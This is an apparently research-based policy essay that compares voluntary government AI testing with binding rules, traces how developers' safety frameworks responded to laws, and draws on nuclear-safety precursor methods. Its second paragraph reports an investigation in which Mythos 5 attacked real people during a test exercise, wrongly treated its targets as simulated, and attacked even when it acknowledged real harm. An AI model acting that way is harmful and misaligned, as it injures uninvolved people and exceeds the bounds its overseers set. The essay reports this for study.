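Many of the published tests concern hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and also solved a second network, which no model had done before (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By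 December, two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest hacking test.

The institute has also reported a failure in its own testing. During an exercise in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test through software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

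In September, the institute's access became less reliable. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1 without first giving it to the institute. According to The Next Web's account of a Financial Times report, this was a first for a major model, and comparable US organizations did get access. Anthropic did not explain. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). By October 11, the administration had reversed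 the request, according to a Telegraph report summarized in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### The American agreements

The US government also has voluntary agreements with developers. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. Other developers made agreements later.

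On paper, the American system is much like the British one. But Washington can also stop an American company from offering a model, as it did with the export-control order of June 2026. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), by July Washington was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer would find it much harder to refuse a request from Washington than one from London, even though both are formally voluntary. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI, so testing skill doesn't explain the difference.

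### Would a law cost the UK its access?

The UK government elected in 2024 promised to regulate frontier AI development but had not done so by July 2025, according to Ritchie and colleagues. In October 2026, the minister for AI promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). However, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

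On October 19, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith's (2026) critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. Even under that interpretation, developers would not automatically have to submit every new model before release, a duty that business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected on December 6.

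Reynolds argued that a legal duty could cut Britain off from the best models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that officials also fear the institute could lose its early access if a new regulator is created. But the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex says an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and the Labour MP Liam Byrne says Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

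Much depends on whether developers would comply with a British law or leave the British market. They have mostly kept selling in the EU under the AI Act, but Ritchie and colleagues note that the UK lacks the EU's power to shape markets. In September the institute lost access to several models even though Parliament had passed no law, which weakens Reynolds's argument. The argument could still hold, because an American administration that objected to companies sharing models voluntarily might object even more to a British law that forced them to.

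### Neither claim meets the six conditions

A claim based on these two systems that binding rules work better than voluntary testing, or the reverse, needs to meet the six conditions for a causal comparison. Each condition is hard to meet for both claims, though not always for the same reasons.

**The treatment.** The EU has legal power and relies mainly on tests that developers arrange. The UK has no such power and tests models itself. Suppose legal power leads developers to fix L more flaws per model, and government testing leads them to fix T more. Comparing the EU with the UK gives

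L − T

If L and T are both 10, the difference between them is zero, even though both policies work well. If L is 5 and T is 10, voluntary testing has the larger effect by 5, and a minister might conclude that the UK should avoid legislation. But if the effects are additive, giving the same testers legal power would raise the total from 10 to 15.

The UK institute publishes some of its results, while the EU's AI Office receives mostly confidential reports. If the EU's duties led to 8 unpublicized fixes, and the UK's tests led to 5 fixes, of which 3 became public, a count of public fixes would show 3 for the UK and none for the EU, even though the EU's duties led to more fixes.

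Randomization inference can't give a p-value below 0.5 when there are only two jurisdictions and one of them is under binding rules. Using developers as the units instead doesn't help, because the same developers appear in both jurisdictions.

The two systems can affect each other's results, a problem known as interference. Fixes prompted by British testers also reach users in the EU, and the systems may support each other in other ways. A developer that needs outside evaluators for its EU report has an extra reason to let the British institute in, and can report the results to the AI Office. A study comparing the two systems would then miss how much British testers contributed to the EU's apparent success and how much EU law contributed to the UK's access.

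OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face less than two weeks before EU enforcement began. The AI Office sent its requests three weeks after that, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing eight days later. A developer that improved its safeguards in the autumn could have been responding to any of these events or to pressure from Washington.

**Adoption.** This is a bigger problem for the claim about voluntary testing, because developers choose which models to submit. If they hold back the ones most likely to embarrass them, the results will be too reassuring. If they mainly submit the ones they are worried about, the testers will seem unusually good at finding flaws. EU law doesn't let developers pick among models above the threshold, but they influenced the code and can choose whether to sign it. British ministers are basing their decision about whether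 to legislate partly on guesses about how developers would react.

### What each system has produced

We can still ask what each system has produced and how much of it would have existed anyway.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Published government evaluations | None known | Several, many of them about hacking |
| Flaws fixed after government tests | None known | Some of OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 |
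| Documents obtained | Public summaries of training data, and confidential material | What developers volunteer |
| Releases delayed or changed by the regulator or testers | None known | None known |

The training-data summaries are the clearest result of the EU's rules. Companies had little other reason to fill in the Commission's template, and some still haven't. The EU deserves less credit for the safety frameworks that developers send to the AI Office, because the leading companies wrote frameworks before the code existed. The law does add a regulator that can demand the unpublished parts of these frameworks.

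The UK can claim full credit for its published evaluations but only some of the credit for what the public learned from them, because Anthropic had already announced that Mythos was dangerously good at hacking. The institute confirmed this independently and ran the same tests on competitors' models, which let people compare them. It also deserves credit for investigating Mythos 5, although its own test had put real people at risk. That investigation came after the model's launch, so it couldn't have led to a fix before release.

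OpenAI provided the best evidence of fixes. In September 2025, it said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. It said some of these reports had led to engineering changes. CAISI separately found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day. The institute's work was not tied to a single launch, so it is unclear how many of the resulting changes came before release.

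It is also unclear how many of these flaws OpenAI would have found without government help. Suppose British testers report 12 flaws in a model, and other testers working separately report 20, including 8 of the same ones. The developer learns of 12 + 20 − 8 = 24 flaws in total, only 4 more than it would have without the British tests. Outsiders can't do this calculation without the developer's records.

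The best-documented change to a release in 2026, Fable 5's new safety filter, came from neither system but followed the American export-control order.

### Questions these systems could answer

Researchers could answer whether legal power gets a government earlier or deeper access to models, which is a much narrower question than which system works better. For each model release, they would record when each government body got access and whether it could switch off the safeguards or read the model's reasoning. Because they would compare the bodies' access to the same model, differences between models would not affect the comparison.

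The first such data don't favor the EU. The British institute published results on Mythos Preview the same month Anthropic announced the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks and about three months after launch, and it didn't get Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web. But ENISA was negotiating for access, so the first evaluation under Article 92 will be a better test of legal power. If the AI Office sees more of a model than British testers do, the law is a likely reason. It might also see the model later than they do, since the Act mainly concerns models already on the EU market.

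The White House's request in September gave researchers a chance to study what British testing adds. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but reportedly did not test GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, which the same company released within weeks of Astra. The reported reason was the security of American systems, not a known flaw in either model, so this gap in testing is less likely than most to reflect how safe the models were. Researchers could count the serious safeguard failures that outsiders found in each model during its first 90 days. Three models are far too few for a firm answer, and outsiders may have attacked some of them harder than others. American authorities were also due to test Sol and Luna, so the comparison would at best show what British tests add to American ones. Mythos 5.1 is less useful for this comparison because nobody outside Anthropic knows why the company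 withheld it.

The institute's records could help show whether developers fix more problems when findings stay confidential. Confidentiality may encourage a company to give testers more access, but customers can't complain about findings they never see if the company does nothing. The institute would have to compare findings of similar severity, because it may keep the most dangerous ones secret, and developers would probably fix those first anyway. Suppose developers fixed 18 of 20 confidential findings within a month, and 6 of 10 that the institute later published. Differences in severity could explain why the rates were 90% and 60%.

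Either government could also supply evidence that the comparison between them lacks. If Parliament gave the institute a legal right to test, the same staff could run the same tests on the same companies, and the change in access and fixes would be an estimate of L. If the AI Office started testing models regularly, the change in the EU would be an estimate of T. Other events could distort both estimates, but each would measure the effect of one policy, whereas comparing the EU with the UK measures only the difference between the effects of two useful policies.

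## Tracing how a single developer responded to a rule

Even without an unaffected developer to compare with Anthropic, a researcher can investigate why Anthropic did a particular thing at a particular time, using a method political scientists call process tracing. The researcher lists rival explanations, works out what evidence to expect if each were true, and looks for that evidence. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, warns that scholars invoke the method more often than they apply it rigorously.

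### Four kinds of evidence

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests of an explanation by how much passing strengthens it and failing weakens it. Suppose detectives suspect a man of a murder in Chicago.

- **Hoop test.** The man must have been in Chicago that day. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but if he was, so were millions of others. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, describes passing this kind of test as necessary for an explanation to survive.
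- **Smoking-gun test.** A witness saw him beside the body with a gun he had just fired. This is close to sufficient to convict him. But few murderers are caught this way, so the lack of such a witness hardly helps him.
- **Straw in the wind.** He owed the victim money, which makes his guilt only slightly more likely.
- **Doubly decisive test.** A camera recorded the killer's face, which will either convict him or clear him. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, people who evaluate programs rarely have evidence this good.

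Bayes' rule turns these descriptions into numbers. The researcher estimates how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true and how likely if it were false. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and

odds afterward = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose a researcher starts with a 0.30 probability that SB 53 caused some change at a developer. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The researcher then finds evidence that is eight times as likely if SB 53 caused the change as if it did not. This multiplies the odds by eight, to about 3.43, which is a probability of 3.43/4.43, or about 0.77.

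The next table starts from the same 30% and uses invented chances for each kind of test.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if SB 53 was the cause | Chance if it wasn't | Belief after finding it | Belief after searching and not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |

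The evidence that raises one person's belief from 30% to 77% raises a skeptic's only from 10% to 47%. But Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research*, argue that the most important step is assessing the likelihood ratio, not the starting belief. The ratio used here, 8, is also a judgment. With a ratio of 3, the first person would end at 56%, and with 15, at 87%. The numbers mainly help other people see which judgment to dispute.

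### Anthropic's compliance framework

On December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail its compliance plans ahead of the law. Anthropic had voluntarily published a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023.

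The claim to test is that SB 53 was the main reason Anthropic published this second document when it did. It has at least three rivals:

- **The EU code.** Anthropic signed the code, and Anthropic described the frameworks it makes mandatory as building on the Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **Prior plans.** The company had revised its voluntary policy several times and might have written something similar anyway.
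- **Public relations.** Anthropic (2025) had endorsed SB 53 that September, so it had an interest in showing that a responsible company could comply easily.

The most important evidence is that Anthropic wrote a separate document, released it just before the deadline and introduced it as its SB 53 framework. The starting beliefs and probabilities below are invented to show where a likelihood ratio of 8 could come from.

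| Main reason | Belief beforehand | Chance of this evidence | Product | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 30% | 80% | 0.24 | 77% |
| EU code | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Prior plans | 25% | 4% | 0.01 | 3% |
| Public relations | 15% | 20% | 0.03 | 10% |

Each final figure is the row's product divided by 0.31, the sum of the four products. The EU code gets a low chance because its duties had applied since August, so they don't explain a release in December. Prior plans would more likely have led to a new version of the voluntary policy. Public relations might explain the early release and the blog post, but Anthropic could have gotten the same publicity by relabeling its existing policy.

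Dates alone would be weaker evidence. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the same day Anthropic released the document, but the announcement was about California.

The separation of the two documents is also consistent with a response to SB 53. Anthropic presented the new document as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic rewrote that February, explains that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and that the company deals with legal definitions such as SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks.

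Another clue is Anthropic's promise, in its compliance framework, to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. Zhu found the wording almost identical to SB 53's. The changelog itself may come from the EU code, which requires one, whereas SB 53 requires only a justification. But the thirty-day deadline points to California, because the EU code gives developers five business days to send an update to the AI Office.

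Zhu could read only the July 2026 version, because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier ones from its portal. The changelog lists changes to risk tiers, thresholds and terminology but not to the thirty-day promise, so the promise was probably there from the start. This inference assumes that the changelog is complete, and Zhu showed that developers often leave changes out of their accounts of revisions. Anyone who saved the December version could check whether it contains the promise.

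The footnote and the thirty-day promise add much less evidence than the announcement, because the three clues are not independent. Once Anthropic had decided to call the document its SB 53 framework, the same lawyers would probably have borrowed the law's wording whatever the company's main reason for writing it. Treating the clues as independent would overstate the evidence, since multiplying three likelihood ratios of 8 gives 512, which would raise a 30% belief above 99%.

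The EU code better explains part of a later revision. In March 2026 Anthropic added preliminary risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which the code covers and the state laws do not. The changelog also refers to "systemic risk", the EU's term. SB 53 probably led Anthropic to publish the document in December, but it doesn't explain everything in it by July. Without SB 53, the EU rules might have led to a similar public document some months later, in which case SB 53 partly just brought publication forward.

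### Did SB 53 change more than the paperwork?

There is much less evidence that SB 53 changed Anthropic's testing or release decisions. The company wrote that much of the compliance framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

The dates of later revisions also suggest that Anthropic sets its thresholds in its voluntary policy and copies them into its compliance framework about two weeks later. It revised the voluntary threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on May 26, 2026, and made a matching change to the compliance framework on June 8. It updated the voluntary policy again on July 8, then brought the compliance framework's threshold for automated research into line on July 24. If Anthropic were making these changes because of SB 53, it would more likely have changed the compliance framework first.

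SB 53 may have preserved some published commitments, however. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the February rewrite removed radiological risks, nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the voluntary policy without explaining why. The compliance framework Anthropic described in July still covered all of them. Without the law, Anthropic might have stopped publishing anything about these risks. Or it might have kept them in the voluntary policy, if it removed them because the compliance framework already covered them. Notes from the discussions before the rewrite could show which explanation is right.

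Zhu traced one commitment that seems to have moved from Anthropic's voluntary policy to its compliance framework. The old voluntary policy called for independent security testing by "industry-renowned" experts. The new one dropped this, and the nearest equivalent is a vaguer statement in the compliance framework that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its published framework, so the company lost some freedom to ignore the commitment, but the commitment now requires less.

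The most consequential change in the February rewrite was that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic (2026) blamed ambiguous test results, an anti-regulatory political climate and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. Williams and Freund attribute the change mainly to competition, and neither account cites SB 53 as a cause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against biological weapons. It had activated them in May 2025, two months before the main disclosure duties were added to SB 53, so the law probably did not cause them.

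A better candidate is the Risk Report, which Anthropic now promises to publish every three to six months. It covers some models that the company uses only internally, and SB 53 requires regular summaries of risks from internal use. Williams and Freund think the reports and summaries contain broadly consistent information. But Anthropic calls a report it wrote in May 2025 an early version of the Risk Report, so it may have already been planning to publish such reports, and the overlap is only weak evidence that SB 53 influenced it.

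Company records could provide stronger evidence. If SB 53 changed testing, at least one test, deadline or approval step must differ from what Anthropic would otherwise have done. Comparing release checklists from before and after the law would show where to look for that difference. A message from a manager delaying a launch until staff finished a test that the law required would be strong evidence that the law changed testing. Nobody outside the company would normally see such a message, so not finding one in public reveals very little about whether the law had an effect.

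### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, almost five months after California's SB 53 took effect and about two months before EU enforcement began. OpenAI says the document serves as both its framework under the California law and the public summary of the framework it owes under the EU code. Legal duties almost certainly led OpenAI to publish it, but the late date makes it harder to credit SB 53 in particular.

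The text draws on both. OpenAI took its thresholds for deaths and damage from California's law, along with a definition of loss of control that refers to murder, assault, extortion and theft. The category of harmful manipulation and the six-monthly check on whether the company's model reports need updating come from Europe. OpenAI's legal department oversees revisions, which also suggests that the company treats the document mainly as a legal obligation.

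OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows how a rule can change a document before it changes any tests. OpenAI lists manipulation as a systemic risk, but it has not worked out risk tiers for it and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) explained that its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

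SB 53 changed xAI's written framework very little. Two days before the law took effect, the company replaced its "Risk Management Framework" with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", a title close to the law's term. Of the 43 commitments Zhu traced from the earlier version, 39 stayed the same, three became stronger and one became weaker. xAI also added five new commitments. The new title and the date suggest that SB 53 prompted the revision, but the company evidently thought it could comply without changing much.

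xAI revised the framework far more heavily on June 30, 2026, with 44 material changes. It had previously promised to deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. It replaced this with general criteria for accepting each "systemic risk". The vocabulary and the date, a month before EU enforcement, suggest the EU code, but a lawyer worried about California's penalties might also have removed a promise that specific.

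SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes. If that duty had led xAI to explain its revisions, there should be an explanation of this one. Zhu found none, so the claim that the duty had this effect fails a hoop test, unless Zhu missed an explanation. xAI could still argue that the law did not require one, since SB 53 doesn't define a material modification.

### Which sources to trust

A researcher looking for smoking-gun evidence has to consider whether the company expected someone to look for it. In the earlier table, this kind of evidence had a 40% chance of appearing if SB 53 was the cause and a 5% chance if it wasn't. Suppose managers know that investigators will read their minutes, and start citing SB 53 for decisions they would have made anyway. If this raises the 5% to 30%, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 1.3, and the same minutes would raise a 30% belief that SB 53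 was the cause to only 36%.

Archived versions are the best source for what a company published and when. For why it ran a test or delayed a release, a reasonable ranking is this:

| Source | What makes it useful | How it can mislead when the company expects scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Records from litigation | Courts can compel companies to produce messages written before the dispute | Staff may discuss sensitive matters by phone, and each side quotes what helps it |
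| 2. Embedded assessors | They can watch decisions and ask follow-up questions | Staff may behave better while the assessors are there |
| 3. Regulator files | False statements can bring penalties | Lawyers write the answers, and may credit the law for old practices |
| 4. Whistleblowers | They may reveal what the company hid | They see part of the company, and cautious managers may tell them less |
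| 5. Staff interviews | They explain motives that nobody wrote down | People repeat the official account or remember their own role generously |
| 6. Archived versions | They fix the wording and the date | The company wrote them for outsiders |

Embedded assessors are new. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An assessor allowed to see only test results could wrongly conclude that a law had no effect, when it had changed the meeting where managers discuss those results. Assessors may also hesitate to criticize a company that could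 end their access.

Outside researchers arrived too late to see how Anthropic or OpenAI worked before SB 53. They could still read older records and give more weight to those that staff wrote before anyone planned to admit outsiders. They are better placed to study Illinois's audits, because they could record how each company works during 2027, before the audits begin.

Whistleblowers at Anthropic can report violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy through an anonymous channel and raise wider concerns through other channels. An increase in reports after a new law could mean more violations, or more confidence that the company won't retaliate.

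Staff accounts are most useful when they go against the company's interest. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky gives a personal account of the February rewrite, which he led. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to its commitments, although it had always been able to revise them. That admission is more credible than a claim that the rewrite improved safety. But he published the account on the day of the announcement, for readers he expected to be upset, so it shouldn't be treated like a note written while he was making the decision.

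Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. In one of them, Meta had narrowed its framework to models that exceed current frontier capabilities, leaving out models that only match them. A researcher who archived only one copy of "version 1.1" would not know the other existed.

### What one case or several can establish

The usual objection to this method, that one company can't represent an industry, is correct about average effects. If tracing showed that SB 53 had delayed one Anthropic launch by two weeks, nobody could infer that it delays launches by two weeks in general.

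One case can refute a general claim. For example, a single well-documented delay caused by SB 53 would disprove the claim that the law has never affected a release. One company may also be a large share of those the law covers, since Brookings estimates that there are only five to eight. If that is right, tracing all of them would remove the need to generalize from a sample, at least about past conduct.

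How far the findings apply to other companies also depends on which company is studied. Anthropic says it already did most of what SB 53 required, so it is one of the least likely companies to have changed its testing because of the law. Evidence that it did would make similar changes at less prepared companies more plausible. Finding no change at Anthropic would be much weaker evidence that the others made none.

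Beach and Pedersen, in *Process Tracing Methods*, distinguish explaining one outcome as fully as possible from testing whether a particular causal mechanism operated in a case. The second is more useful for generalizing, because a researcher can look for the same mechanism elsewhere. Suppose SB 53 led Anthropic's lawyers to review each launch, and a review caught a missing test. The researcher could check for the same sequence at OpenAI, which is fairly similar, and then at xAI, which is less so. If it doesn't occur at xAI, that suggests the mechanism depends on some condition, such as the size of the legal team. Two companies could also reach the same result for different reasons, and a researcher who only counted changed frameworks would miss the difference.

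Several uncertain cases can support a firm conclusion. Imagine that a researcher has traced four developers and puts the chance that SB 53 changed their testing at 90%, 80%, 50% and 20%. If those judgments are independent, the chance that it changed none of them is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008

so it almost certainly changed at least one. The expected number is 2.4. The judgments would not be independent if the researcher had trusted the same kind of misleading minutes at all four.

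Tracing can also follow a rule's influence from one company to another. Such influence makes most statistical comparisons unreliable. If xAI copied a test from Anthropic's framework and Anthropic had introduced the test because of SB 53, records from both companies could show the whole chain. The method is weakest when a law prevents something from happening. If a company's managers knew the law required a test and so never considered dropping it, they may have left no record of a decision.

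## What nuclear power and aviation show about judging safety rules

Nuclear and aviation disasters have for decades been too rare to show directly whether a safety rule works, so both industries study smaller failures that could have led to one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing AI with nuclear technology, finds researchers quite optimistic that AI safety regulation can build on such methods. The methods are good at finding dangers that need fixing, but much weaker at showing which rule made an industry safer.

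### Estimating the risk of a meltdown

A probabilistic risk assessment breaks a disaster into steps that are common enough to measure, then multiplies their probabilities. Its basic tool is the event tree, which starts with a mishap and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first such assessment for commercial nuclear power.

Suppose a reactor loses its main feedwater, which carries away heat. An emergency supply should take over. If it fails, operators can try to restore it, and a backup system can inject water into the reactor's cooling circuit. A relief valve may also open to release pressure and then stick, letting coolant escape. With invented probabilities, two branches of the tree end in core damage:

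| What goes wrong after the loss of main feedwater | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency feedwater fails, operators don't restore it in time, and backup injection fails | 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.00001 |
| Emergency feedwater works, but a relief valve sticks open, operators don't stop the leak in time, and backup injection fails | 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.00001 |

The total probability of core damage after a loss of main feedwater is 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. If the plant loses main feedwater once every two years, these losses add 0.5 × 0.00002 = 0.00001 to the yearly risk of core damage, or about one event every 100,000 years. A full assessment adds up the risks from many such event trees. Engineers can estimate these risks without waiting for accidents because tests and everyday operation show how often pumps and valves fail.

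Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards understates the chance that both will fail if one fault can disable both. If two breakers each failed independently once in 1,000 attempts, they would fail together once in a million. In February 1983, both breakers that should have automatically shut down the Salem 1 reactor failed to open, and three days later both failed again. The same latch problem had disabled both.

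### Scoring near misses

In March 1979, a loss of feedwater and a stuck relief valve led to severe core damage at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. That summer, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up the Accident Sequence Precursor program, which estimates how close each mishap at a plant came to damaging the core. In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, Sattison (2004) explains that the program had good data from the start. The law requires plants to report safety failures, the NRC keeps permanent inspectors at each plant, and penalties can be severe, so compliance is "virtually absolute".

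To score an event, analysts assign a probability of 1 to the failures that happened and leave the other probabilities in the tree unchanged. If a plant lost both its main and emergency feedwater but operators restored the emergency supply, the tree above gives a 1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%, chance that the event would have ended in core damage. In a similar event at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 1985, operators cut off the emergency feedwater by mistake after the main supply failed. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) also puts that event at 1 in 100. The program counts an event as a precursor if the probability is at least about one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

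Analysts also score equipment that was out of order while nothing else went wrong. If a broken generator raises the risk of core damage by 0.00004 a year and stays broken for three months, its score is 0.00001.

Adding up the scores and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives a rough accident rate even when no accidents have happened. If 100 reactors run for ten years and their precursors add up to 0.05, the estimated rate is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 per reactor-year. Ten years without a meltdown would, by itself, only rule out rates above about 0.003 per reactor-year. But the much lower estimate depends on the probabilities in the event trees. If backup injection really fails half the time instead of one time in twenty, the feedwater event above should have scored 0.1, ten times the score the program gave it.

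### What the precursor record can show

The first precursor study examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors and estimated 0.0023 severe core-damage accidents per reactor-year. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate was 0.00016, about fourteen times lower. The NRC had ordered many changes to plants after Three Mile Island, and Sattison attributes the improvement to more reliable systems, added protection and failures that were less closely linked. But the first estimate included the Three Mile Island accident, according to the NRC, so 1980 and 1981, which had no meltdown, would have looked safer even if the new requirements had done nothing.

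Later counts are hard to compare because the program kept changing its methods. It reported 63 precursors for 1985 and 32 for 1988, a fall of about half. Between those counts, it stopped including events that scored below one in a million. Only 40 of the 1985 events met that threshold, so the comparable fall is from 40 to 32, or 20%. The risk models also changed, and some later ones gave plants credit for backup equipment that earlier models left out. Sattison concludes that the reports can't support conclusions about overall risk trends.

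The record of the worst near misses is more convincing. The NRC lists twelve significant precursors in the 1980s, three in the 1990s, one in 2002, and none between then and July 2024. Changes in scoring probably don't explain a decline that large. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, by Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, also finds major improvements since Three Mile Island, and a recent core-damage rate similar to the rate estimated in risk assessments. But its method borrows elements of those assessments, so the agreement is only a partial check on them.

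Precursors are useful for judging a rule only if they predict accidents, and there is some evidence that they do. Three Mile Island Unit 2 had a significant precursor in April 1978, eleven months before the accident, when relief valves on its steam lines stuck open for about four minutes. Davis-Besse had at least five significant precursors by 1985, and in 2002 inspectors found that its reactor vessel head had degraded. But six other plants had significant precursors in 1978 and no meltdown the next year. There have been too few meltdowns to test the relationship statistically.

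The NRC still uses these data to judge its own rules. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts ten precursors in 2024 and 74 over ten years, the lowest ten-year total in the program's history. It finds no statistically significant increase and infers that the agency's oversight remains effective. But a flat trend can't show what would have happened with less oversight. The test is also weak because two events, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the decade's total risk, so one more event like them could have changed the result.

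### The industry's own inspectors

Three Mile Island also led the nuclear industry to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. The Institute inspects plants, grades them confidentially and shares lessons among operators. Operators had good reason to cooperate, since another accident at any plant could have threatened the whole industry. Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this shared risk. It draws on well over a hundred interviews and presents the Institute as a surprising success of self-regulation.

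Plant safety improved. The NRC recorded over 500 unplanned reactor shutdowns in 1985 and about 50 in fiscal 2007, and workers' total radiation dose fell by more than 80%. It is much harder to say how much of this the Institute caused. It started while the NRC was ordering changes to plants and operators were gaining experience with fairly new reactors. It also covered the whole American industry, so there were no plants outside it for comparison. Wolak and Taylor credit its monitoring and strong incentives as one of several reasons for the industry's record.

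Rees's interviews can show how the Institute influenced particular managers, as process tracing can for AI developers, but not what share of the roughly 450 avoided shutdowns was due to its inspections. A researcher might compare plants that the Institute inspected early with those it inspected later, but managers knew that inspectors were coming and could prepare.

Differences among plants can tell researchers more than national totals. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors with longer licensing reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. Stricter review may have made these reactors safer, or they may have been safer anyway for reasons the data don't capture. Today's official ratings would be less useful for this kind of study because they hardly distinguish among plants. In the NRC's assessment for 2025, only five of 95 reactors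 were in the second of five performance categories (Davies 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category*).

### Did selling nuclear plants make them less safe?

Around 2000, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold or spun off about half of America's nuclear reactors. The new owners sold power at market prices, while the remaining utilities still charged regulated prices. Critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) tested this with difference-in-differences, comparing changes in safety at the divested reactors with changes at reactors still under price regulation.

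The study had several advantages over any study of frontier AI. It covered about a hundred reactors, and roughly half of them changed hands, at different times, with a median date of 2001. Hausman used the reactors that utilities kept to measure how safety was changing nationwide, and also controlled for differences in plant size and technology. One federal regulator had been collecting the same kinds of safety data from both groups for years.

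No reactor melted down, so Hausman used four substitutes:

- initiating events, which are unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction
- fires
- escalated enforcement actions by the regulator
- workers' exposure to radiation

All four fell at the divested plants relative to the others. In a summary of the study, Hausman (2014) says the estimates were noisy because unsafe events are rare, but held up under several ways of analyzing the data. The divested plants also generated more electricity, an increase that other economists had put at 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A plant that runs more has more chances to malfunction, so the improvement in safety is more impressive.

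Hausman argues that an accident or forced shutdown costs an owner more when the plant earns market prices. Utilities had less incentive to prevent either because regulators let them recover their costs. This explanation depends on a strict safety regulator that can close a dangerous plant, so the result doesn't show that the NRC could safely relax its rules. Hausman also warns that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs, and that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly.

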